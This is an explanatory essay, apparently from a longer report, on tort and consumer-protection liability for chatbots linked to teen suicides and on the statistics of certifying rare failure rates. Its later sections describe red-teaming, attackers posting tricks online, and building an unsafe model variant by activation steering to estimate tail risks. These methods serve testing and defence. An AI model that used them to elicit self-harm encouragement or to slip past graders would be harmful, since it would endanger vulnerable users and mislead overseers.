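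That result depends almost entirely on the risk to people whose conversations are cut off, which no study has measured. Ending conversations would be safer than the present design if fewer than one in 11,250 of these people came to serious harm, and safer than the supportive classifier if fewer than one in 42,500 did. In California, the operator would have to persuade jurors that ending conversations would have done too much harm, while in a state that follows the Restatement, the family would have to persuade them that it would not have.

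The time limit looks worthwhile on its own, since it costs $1 million and prevents 0.3 injuries, valued at $3 million. Once the operator has installed the supportive classifier, however, the limit prevents only a quarter of the remaining 80 failures, or 0.2 injuries, and causes about as many by cutting people off, so the operator spends $1 million for no net benefit. Jurors should therefore judge a proposed safeguard by how much it would add to those already in place, and a company with good safeguards has a real defence against the claim that it could always have added another.

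Even with the supportive classifier running, 80 teenagers a year would receive a reply that encourages self-harm. The design could still pass a risk-benefit test. Under the literal reading of California's vetoed bill, however, the operator could not offer the chatbot to children, because it would remain foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm.

### How the courts have received the claims

These cases usually begin with a dispute over whether a chatbot is a product. In Megan Garcia's case, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, argued that its app was a service, that product liability law does not cover ideas, that the company had no legal duty to her son, and that the First Amendment barred the suit. It compared the case to failed suits over music, films and video games. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) reproduces these arguments.

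In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in Orlando allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. She held that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had alleged, for example, that the company did not confirm users' ages and that it programmed its characters to imitate human mannerisms. Conway also found that the company had a duty of care because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. She dismissed the claim that the company had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

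At that early stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway decided only that Garcia could try to prove them. The case then settled, and other judges do not have to follow the ruling. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman suggests that early victories like this may give plaintiffs "false hope". But he also thinks plaintiffs' lawyers could overrun the AI industry and end it.

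*Raine v. OpenAI* is now part of a larger proceeding. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination of 13 suits against OpenAI in January 2026, over one plaintiff lawyer's objections. Other accounts put the number at 12. Coordination lets one judge manage shared evidence and legal questions, but each family still has its own case. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by 1 December there were 33 suits, now before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. One of the newer plaintiffs is a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026, a year after Adam Raine.

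OpenAI argues in these cases that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out strict product liability. The families answer that they are suing over design decisions, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists this dispute among the open issues, along with free speech and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post.

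Even if OpenAI convinces the court that its chatbot is not a product, the families can continue with their negligence claims. In California's cases against social media companies, Judge Carolyn Kuhl decided that the platforms were not products but let negligence claims proceed. The families would lose the advantage of making OpenAI prove that its design was worth the risk, and would have to prove that the company had been careless.

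In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. A separate state case concerns his mother's death. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit, finding "substantial doubt" that the state proceedings would resolve all its issues (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Federal and state judges could therefore reach different conclusions about the same product.

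The eight states that sued OpenAI over its safety claims in October 2026 are relying on consumer protection laws, not tort law. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite the 12+ and 13+ age ratings OpenAI claimed for its app and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as examples of a false appearance of safety. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

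OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will continue to improve them. It said that its version for teenagers has safeguards to reduce their exposure to self-harm content, and that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use the chatbot do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. The usage figure is evidence that the product is useful, which would matter in a risk-benefit test. It is a weaker answer to a charge of deception, because a useful product can still have misleading advertisements.

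To prove deception, a state has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead. It generally does not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death or that a better design existed. A company that described its failure rate accurately would have a good defence, even if the rate was high, but would then have to defend the rate itself in a tort case. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are asking courts to order changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users, as well as civil penalties and damages. Meta's $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August, which also requires new safety measures for children, suggests how much pressure such suits can create.

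### The AI LEAD Act and the new European rules

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 to settle in federal law whether AI systems are products. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would classify them as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. As under the Restatement, a claimant alleging defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable, for example if it substantially modified the system.

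The bill would help a family a great deal in a state whose judges regard software as a service, but it might add little in California, where the state's own test places more of the burden on the company. The bill would let states keep stronger protections, which helps plaintiffs but leaves companies with the varied state rules that many want Congress to replace.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect". Judges must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the group the product is meant for, and the effect of any ability to go on learning after release. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

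Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive gives them help that American plaintiffs usually lack. A court can presume that a product is defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules that should have prevented the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, claimants may only need to show that a defect is likely. Compensation covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health. In most countries, companies can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

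An older European ruling comes closer to liability for what a product might do. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a pacemaker could count as defective because others in its series had an abnormally high risk of failure, even if nobody had shown that this one was faulty. That reasoning could cover a chatbot with an abnormal failure rate. But "abnormal" implies comparison with an acceptable rate, which an incapability standard does not allow for.

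The directive's recitals, the introductory notes that help judges interpret it, also state that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that printing wrong health advice did not make a newspaper defective. A chatbot company could rely on the recitals and this ruling to argue that a reply is information. The better answer is that the software is the product and replying is part of how it works, as giving directions is for a navigation system. European courts have not yet chosen between these views.

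### Causation and hindsight

Suicide rarely has a single cause, and judges traditionally treated it as the person's own act rather than the result of someone else's carelessness. OpenAI relies on this difficulty in proving causation in the Raine case. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a filing that a full reading of the chat history shows the death "was not caused by ChatGPT".

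In California, a defendant's conduct must be a substantial factor in causing the harm, but it doesn't have to be the only cause. A trivial contribution doesn't qualify, and conduct generally doesn't either if the same harm would have happened without it. A teenager's earlier illness therefore doesn't by itself defeat the claim. The illness may strengthen the argument about duty, since a child who has disclosed suicidal thoughts is at obvious risk, but also makes it harder to show that a different reply would have saved the child's life.

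Statistics alone will seldom settle the matter. If a harmful reply raises a user's risk of serious injury from R₀ to R₁, the share of injuries among such users that are due to the reply is

(R₁ − R₀) / R₁

If harmful replies raise the risk of injury from 1 to 2 per cent, they cause 50 per cent of the injuries, just short of the "more likely than not" standard that a civil plaintiff must meet. If the risk rises from 3 to 4 per cent, the share falls to 25 per cent, although the replies cause the same number of extra injuries. A rule that relied only on averages would therefore deny compensation to the most vulnerable users. Chatbot cases usually have much better evidence, because the company has a record of the conversation. Jurors can see whether the user was planning to ask a parent for help and what the chatbot replied.

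Claims that a chatbot failed to intervene face a further obstacle. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that a church's counsellors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist, partly because such a duty might discourage people from offering counselling. Operators could make the same argument about chatbots that try to comfort lonely people. This argument is much weaker when the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or when the company designed and sold the product that created the risk. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has also barred companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

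Hindsight is a more serious threat to fair verdicts. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people to judge whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. About three-quarters of those who didn't know the outcome thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of those who were told that a flood had happened found the city negligent for not taking it. Jurors in a chatbot case already know that a teenager has died when they read the transcript, so every warning sign in it is easy to see.

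In California, a plaintiff generally cannot use later safety improvements to prove negligence, because allowing this might discourage companies from making them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases. In a case of that kind, a family could point to the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after the Raines sued. This would help show that the controls were feasible, but not that a reasonable company would have recognised the need for them a year earlier.

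Experts can reduce hindsight bias by testing the proposed safeguard on the fatal conversation and on a large sample of others from the same period, including harmless ones and ones in which the chatbot helped. They could then report how often it would have interrupted them. A filter that catches the fatal conversation is a strong candidate for a reasonable alternative design if it interrupts one in 10,000 others, but not if it interrupts one in ten. The company's records may show what it knew at the time. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), plaintiffs are likely to ask for internal safety evaluations and red-teaming results.

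### Speech and the limits of acting after harm

American courts have usually rejected attempts to hold artists and publishers liable for suicides. In 1988 a California appeal court dismissed a suit by the parents of a 19-year-old who had died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment also gave its users a right to receive its characters' messages. Judge Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that a language model's output is speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by one should count.

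Her distinction between the app and the ideas within it works well for age checks, memory and session limits, but less well for the central complaint in most of these cases, that the chatbot encouraged self-harm. That harm comes from the meaning of the chatbot's words, so the claim most closely tied to the death is also the most exposed to a free speech defence. Plaintiffs can try to avoid this problem by suing over the missing output filter, but a judge might reply that a duty to filter certain messages is still a rule about content.

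The argument for liability is stronger against a chatbot company than it was against Osbourne because a chatbot, unlike a song, writes for one person and can take account of what that person has just disclosed. But a broad duty to avoid upsetting replies could push companies to block honest discussion of suicide. If a court limited liability to encouragement that follows clear signs of risk, novels, history lessons and most ordinary conversations would be unaffected.

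Section 230 is a weaker defence for chatbot companies than for social media companies. Mekelburg reports in *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* that Kuhl ruled in the social media cases that Section 230 does not apply as long as plaintiffs do not seek "to hold the provider liable for allowing that content to exist". They can still sue over a platform's design or operation. Chatbot plaintiffs have a further argument, because the text they complain about came from the company's own system, not from another user.

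Tort law's most basic weakness is that it acts only after someone has been harmed. The threat of damages can still make companies more careful beforehand, especially when lawyers can obtain their internal test results. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, explains that this threat may be too weak because some companies cannot pay for all the harm they cause and some victims never sue. Many parents, for example, will never learn that they have a claim because they will never see their children's conversations with the model.

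Settlements compensate families without establishing what the law requires of other companies. More than two years after Sewell Setzer's death, American courts still have not decided whether a chatbot is a product. Safety rules that operators must follow before they admit children, such as California's requirements for risk assessments and audits, can take effect earlier than lawsuits. They also produce evidence a jury can later use to decide whether a company's design was reasonable.

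## What a clean test result can and cannot show

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 simulated conversations with teenagers in distress and finds no reply that encourages self-harm. The true failure rate could be zero, but it could also be one in 10,000 conversations, because a chatbot with that rate would pass the same test about three times out of four. Statisticians can calculate the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result if the test meets some demanding conditions.

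### The rule of three

If a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance of n conversations in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance shrinks as p grows. The 95 per cent upper confidence bound is the value of p at which it falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

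p ≈ 3/n

If a model produces no failures in n test conversations, the rule of three gives 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. A clean run of 3,000 conversations therefore supports the claim "below 1 in 1,000", and the claim "below 1 in a million" takes about 3 million. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The 95 per cent describes how often the method works. If auditors gave the 3,000-conversation test to many chatbots that each fail once in 1,000 conversations, about 5 per cent would pass by luck. If an operator tests 14 slightly different versions of such a chatbot, there is about an even chance that at least one will pass, and the operator could publish only that result. The bound is therefore valid only if the auditor knows about every test the operator ran.

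A test with a few failures also gives a bound. If the tester finds k failures in n conversations, the exact bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i conversations out of n. The left side is the chance of seeing k failures or fewer. For rare failures, the solution is close to a fixed number divided by n.

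| Failures found | Bound is about | Bound with 3,000 conversations | Conversations needed for "below 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.16% | 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 0.26% | 7,750 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 0.35% | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 0.57% | 17,000 |

An operator can therefore tolerate one failure if it is willing to run a larger test. For example, *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot, and found three missed mentions of self-injury. Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, employs four of the paper's six authors. Three misses in 20,000 is one in about 6,700, but the upper bound is 7.75/20,000, or one in about 2,600, and even that assumes the reviewers found every miss.

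### From a rate to a number of people

A failure rate of one in a million sounds negligible. If a chatbot with that rate has a million relevant conversations, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−1) ≈ 63 per cent

ChatGPT reaches that volume quickly. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 1.2 million people a week have conversations with it that include explicit signs of suicidal plans or intent. If each of them has one such conversation a week and one in a million goes wrong, the chance of at least one failure in a week is 70 per cent, and OpenAI should expect about 62 failures a year. The next table shows how many weekly failures would still be possible after a clean test.

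| Clean test conversations | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week still possible among 1.2 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 120 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 12 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1.2 |

The 1.2 million figure is uncertain. It counts only explicit signs, so it leaves out teenagers who merely hint. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05 per cent of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, which would be a million messages a day if users send two billion. The company warned that its estimates may change materially, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on such rare events. Estimates can also vary widely with the definition used. According to epocrates, a medical information service, an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations classed 0.21 per cent as related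 to mental health when it counted only real people seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90 per cent when it counted any conversation in which the subject came up. An operator that multiplies a failure rate by a number of users should therefore publish a range.

Suppose OpenAI wanted to be 95 per cent confident that ChatGPT had a 95 per cent chance of going a whole year without a failure among these users. The failure rate would have to be below about one in 1.2 billion conversations. To show this, the company would need about 3.6 billion clean conversations, as many as these users have in 58 years.

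### A problem that aircraft engineers met first

Engineers faced the same arithmetic when they began to fly aircraft by computer. Regulators commonly asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That is less extravagant than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor may conclude from a long period of perfect operation. For an assessor with no prior opinion about the software, the chance that it will run for a further time t after running without failure for a time t₀ is

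t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without failure. For a 95 per cent chance of a year without failure, the assessor would need to have seen 19 such years. This is less than the 58 in the ChatGPT example because the formula averages over all the failure rates the software might have, whereas a confidence bound is based on one of the highest.

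An assessor needs to do less testing if they have good grounds for a strong belief that the software is reliable. A developer's record provides weaker grounds than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a company had released ten chatbots and all were safe, the chance that its next one would be safe is 11 in 12.

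Fixing each failure as it appears also brings diminishing returns, since testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In test data Littlewood and Strigini analysed, a command and control system's estimated time between failures rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability improved less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold.

In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached an equally discouraging conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a flight system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, before they could expect to see a failure. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real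 time. If a system received only one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, 16 days of testing would be enough.

Chatbots partly fit this exception. A computer can simulate in minutes a conversation that may take a user months, and it can run thousands of simulations at once. If each took five minutes and 10,000 ran side by side, 3 million would take 25 hours. Three million is about 60 times as many as Transluce ran for all 77 model versions in its August 2026 evaluation, but a large company could afford that many. The number of tests needed is thus a smaller obstacle for chatbots than it was for aircraft. Making the simulated conversations resemble real ones and judging them correctly is harder, and the rule of three assumes that testers have done both.

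### Conversations that are not independent

A tester could reach 3,000 replies with only 150 conversations of 20 replies each. These replies are not independent, because each becomes part of the input for the next. Survey statisticians correct for such clustering by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of replies in a conversation and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.2, the 3,000 replies are worth only 625, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 200. A clean test gives no information about ρ for failures, since there were none to compare. The cautious course is to count conversations, which gives a bound of 3/150, or 2 per cent.

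Repeating the same prompts causes a similar problem, because it reveals very little about how a model would answer other prompts. Stamatis and colleagues put the 30 questions from the RAND study to several newer models 100 times each. In the highest-risk group, which has six questions, GPT-5.1 gave direct answers 82 times in 600, or 13.67 per cent of the time. One question accounted for 81 of them. If the test had not included that question, testers would have seen one direct answer in 500 replies and calculated an upper bound of just under 1 per cent for the rate of direct answers.

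The same caution applies to much larger tests. Transluce's 50,000 conversations come to about 650 per model version, spread over 157 simulated users. A version with no failures in 650 independent conversations would have an upper bound of about 0.5 per cent on its failure rate. If failures depend mainly on who the user is, the effective sample size is 157 and the bound rises to about 1.9 per cent.

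A conversation can also gradually become dangerous and fail as a whole when no single reply does. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. The paper matches risky conversations with harmless ones that also have eight user messages, so that a detector cannot succeed just by flagging longer conversations. A filter that scores each message separately may approve every message in a dangerous conversation, and an auditor who scores replies separately could report a clean result where a clinician reading the same conversation from start to finish would fail it.

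### Test users who differ from real ones

The rule of three applies only to conversations like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software, whose reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. Operators usually make their tests harder than everyday use, which tends to make the bound on the failure rate too high. Ash failed 0.4 to 11.3 per cent of the time on published test sets about suicide and self-injury, far more often than in the audit of real conversations. Part of the gap arose because the researchers ran the test sets on Ash's model without its separate classifier, which was working in the real conversations.

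The more dangerous mistake is to leave something out. Suppose that a share u of real conversations is of a kind the test does not contain, such as those that continue for months. Those conversations could all fail without affecting the test result, so the bound on the overall rate is roughly

3/n + u

If the test omits 1 per cent of users' conversations, even a billion clean results cannot lower this bound below 1 per cent. The operator needs other evidence about the missing part, such as a smaller test aimed at it. To claim a rate below one in a million, the operator would have to account for nearly every kind of conversation its users have.

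Simulated teenagers may also fail to behave as their designers intended. In the validation study of VERA-MH, Bentley and colleagues instructed models to play users who disclosed their suicidal thoughts to a low, moderate or high degree. Clinicians who read the conversations agreed with the intended degree only 36.5 per cent of the time, although most mismatches were by one step. They rated how realistically the users communicated at 2.9 out of 5 on average, and remarked that the users tended to repeat themselves. A test planned to include 1,000 conversations with teenagers who barely hint at despair might therefore contain far fewer, and chatbots handle such hints badly.

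### Updates and attackers

An operator tests one version of its system and then changes it. Littlewood and Strigini warned that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that running the repaired software for a long time seems to be the only way to gain confidence in the repair. If an operator updates its chatbot every month, a strict auditor would restart the test count every month. A more lenient auditor might accept a smaller test after a small change, but nobody can reliably measure the size of a change to a language model.

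Attackers undermine the assumption that future conversations will resemble past ones. A chatbot might fail once in a million conversations with users at risk. If someone then posts a trick online that makes it fail half the time, and one in 10,000 of these users tries it, the failure rate rises to about 51 in a million, although the software has not changed. The earlier test result was correct for users who did not know the trick.

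### Errors in grading

A clean result means that the grader flagged nothing. If the grader catches a share s of real failures, the chance that it flags nothing in n conversations is (1 − sp)^n, and the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

Bentley and colleagues' model graders caught between 77.4 and 84.9 per cent of the worst ratings. With the weakest grader, 3,000 clean conversations support a bound of one in 774 instead of one in 1,000. A tester can make up for this modest loss by running 30 per cent more conversations.

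The loss is modest only if the grader misses failures at random. Suppose half of a chatbot's failures are blatant and the grader catches 95 per cent of them, while the other half are subtle and it catches 5 per cent. Overall it catches 50 per cent, so 3,000 clean conversations would give a bound of one in 500. But the developers have probably used the same grader to find and fix failures before the final test, in which case most of the remaining failures will be subtle. If all of them are, the true bound is 3/(0.05 × 3,000), or one in 50.

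| Share of failures the grader catches | Bound after 3,000 clean conversations | Clean conversations needed for "below 1 in a million" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 84.9% | 1 in 849 | 3.5 million |
| 77.4% | 1 in 774 | 3.9 million |
| 50% | 1 in 500 | 6 million |
| 5% | 1 in 50 | 60 million |

Running the same grader again hardly helps, because it would mostly repeat its own mistakes. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of their four graders five times on the same conversations, each grader gave almost the same results every time, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98. A second grader from another company is more useful. If two graders each missed 20 per cent of failures independently, both would miss only 4 per cent. The true figure is likely to be higher, because some failures are harder to detect than others, and a failure that one grader misses is more likely to be missed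 by the other. Littlewood and Strigini make the same argument about programs written by separate teams, which tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

False alarms don't weaken the bound, provided that people check them, but checking them takes a lot of time. If a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of 3 million harmless conversations, clinicians have 30,000 to read. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. A tired clinician may also dismiss a real failure as a false alarm. OpenAI accepts some false alarms in its detection system to catch a useful share of the unsafe conversations. A second automatic check can reduce the reading. Ash's safeguards, for example, combine a classifier that flags messages readily with a slower language model that screens out false alarms. The second check may discard some real failures too, so a tester who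 uses one has to include its misses when calculating s.

### Why red-teaming gives no failure rate

The failure rate in a population of users is

p = Σ P(x) × f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs x, P(x) is how often users produce that input, and f(x) is the chance that the chatbot fails when it receives it. Red-teamers search for inputs with a high f(x). They learn almost nothing about P(x), because they choose their inputs for the damage they do and not for how often teenagers type them. A locksmith who opens a front door in four minutes has learned something about the lock, but not how many houses in the street will be burgled this year.

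Red-teaming measures the effort needed to cause a failure. The rule of three works here too, with hours in place of conversations. If testers of a certain skill work for 300 hours without causing a failure, and their chance of causing one is the same in every hour, they can be 95 per cent confident that people with that skill cause fewer than one failure per 100 hours on average. The assumption of a constant chance is doubtful because attackers learn as they go.

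Automated attacks have the same limitation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that software optimising inputs to cause failures can find ones too rare to occur in practice. It can also miss common failures by searching the wrong kinds of input or settling on a suboptimal attack. An operator still needs red-teaming to find weaknesses before malicious or curious users do, but should report the result as a measure of the effort spent, alongside a failure rate measured separately.

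### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Researchers have found ways to estimate low probabilities without waiting for the failures to happen. The most direct is importance sampling, which Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, adapted to language models. They first make an unsafe version of the model. To do this, they compare its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on safe and unsafe examples, and add the average difference to its calculations. They sample replies from the unsafe version, have a judge mark the harmful ones, and count each harmful reply with the weight

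(probability under the real model) / (probability under the unsafe version)

Suppose the real model gives a particular harmful reply with probability one in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it with probability one in ten. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, the reply will appear about 50 times. Each appearance has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In 500 samples from the real model, the tester would probably not have seen the reply at all.

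Angell and colleagues matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that testing one reply per request can be misleading. They gave five models 313 openly harmful requests without any jailbreak. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply, but it failed at least once on 74 per cent when the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B had the same failure rate with single replies but failed at least once on only 64 per cent with 10,000, a difference in safety that the single-reply test did not detect.

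The method estimates the risk for one input at a time, and a harmless rewording can change that risk by several orders of magnitude. The tester also needs the model's internal activations and exact probabilities, which outsiders rarely get for commercial chatbots. The models in the study were small and answered single messages, so nobody has shown that the method works for a conversation that becomes harmful over 50 turns. A tester who builds an unsafe version of the model by studying blatant encouragement may get one that seldom produces subtle encouragement, which would make the estimate for subtle failures unreliable.

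Jones and colleagues address the variation between inputs by extrapolating from the worst ones. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability, the chance that it brings out the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest one grows as they add queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to predict rare floods, suggests that if Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold.

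Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then cause a failure about once in 60 attempts, even though the worst query the tester has seen would cause one only once in 10,000 attempts.

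In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings for this task, it was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. A developer can use such forecasts as a warning that a model with clean test results will fail after release. They are too rough to support a promise to parents, since a factor of ten is roughly the difference between one failure a week and twelve in the ChatGPT example. The researchers also tested forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and they assumed that future queries would resemble the test queries. They left uncertainty estimates for later work, so their method produces a best guess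 and not an upper confidence bound.

Certification is meant to give a proven limit instead of a guess, but the limit quickly weakens as conversations get longer. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 0.99, the obvious guarantee for k turns is 0.99^k, which is 82 per cent for 20 turns and 37 per cent for 100. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) improves on this by grouping the states of a conversation into modes. It separately certifies how likely the conversation is to stay safe within a mode and when moving between modes. This makes the guarantee about twice as high. Doubling the 100-turn guarantee would raise it to 73 per cent, which would still allow a failure in more than a quarter of conversations. The six models tested were safer than their certified limits, so the limits were correct but underestimated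 the models' safety.

### Monitoring after release

An operator can avoid unrealistic tests by reviewing real conversations, and a popular chatbot has plenty of them. If the operator randomly sampled 300,000 conversations with users at risk, graded them perfectly and found no failures, it could claim a failure rate below one in 100,000. ChatGPT has four times that many such conversations in a week. But any failure found this way has already reached a user.

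Monitoring results also depend on which conversations the monitors read. In the audit of Ash, a language model screened all 20,000 conversations four times, and clinicians read only those that it flagged and Ash's own classifier had missed. The researchers required at least one flag in the four runs for the first 10,000 conversations and at least three for the other 10,000. Stamatis and colleagues therefore call their result a lower bound on real failures. They could have obtained an upper bound by also having clinicians read a random sample of the roughly 19,200 unflagged conversations. If the clinicians had read 3,000 and found nothing, there could still have been up to about 19 missed cases among the rest, in addition to the three they knew of.

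OpenAI has published little that would let outsiders make such a calculation. In October 2025 it estimated that the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standard had dropped by 65 per cent since it introduced new safeguards, but it did not give the rate itself. A 65 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent or from one in 10,000 to about one in 29,000. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* also describes a tiny monitoring team that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Even automatic alerts need checking after release, as Chakarian (2026) shows in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*.

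Jones and colleagues suggest a form of monitoring that could give a warning before anyone is harmed. An operator would take a sample of real messages, generate many replies to each without showing them to users, and estimate the probability that each message elicits a bad reply. The operator would then track the highest probability. If it rose from one in a million to one in 1,000 over a few weeks, engineers could act before a bad reply reached a user.

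Small operators cannot rely on monitoring to the same extent. If a companion app has 2,000 conversations a year with users at risk, the upper bound on its failure rate after a year without failures is 0.15 per cent. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take 1,500 such years, with no updates to the app.

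## What an honest certificate would say

A certificate is a signed claim, and it is honest if the evidence supports the claim and the wording does not lead readers to believe more than the evidence shows. An operator might ask someone to certify that its chatbot is incapable of encouraging self-harm, that it encourages self-harm at less than a stated rate in ordinary use, or that skilled attackers spent a stated number of hours trying to make it encourage self-harm and did not succeed.

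### Three claims and who could sign them

"Incapable of encouraging self-harm" is a claim about every possible input. If a chatbot has 300 fixed answers, a clinician who has read them all and an engineer who has confirmed that the program cannot send anything else could together sign a certificate making that claim. Nobody could honestly sign one for a general chatbot, even after ten million harmless conversations. Adding the word "foreseeably" would not help, because the signer would then be certifying a legal conclusion that no court has defined.

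Evidence can support the claim that a chatbot's failure rate in ordinary use is below 1 in 10,000 conversations, at 95 per cent confidence. The signer needs a definition of failure, a random sample of real conversations, a grader with a known error rate and a system that stayed the same throughout the test. An independent auditor could sign if it drew the sample itself and saw the results of every other test the operator ran. If it tested only simulated teenagers, it could not certify the rate for real users. The certificate should avoid the phrase "95 per cent certain to be safe", because a chatbot that fails once in 11,000 conversations is within the bound but still harms people.

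"No failure found after 300 hours of skilled attack" is the easiest claim to sign, because the head of the testing team needs only accurate records, but it is also the easiest to misuse. Two experts working 150 hours each will find more failures than 300 students working an hour each, and an operator can make the result look better by forbidding certain techniques. The signer should therefore state the testers' experience, their tools and any restrictions. Good testers usually find a failure, so the time to the first one is often more useful than a report of no failures.

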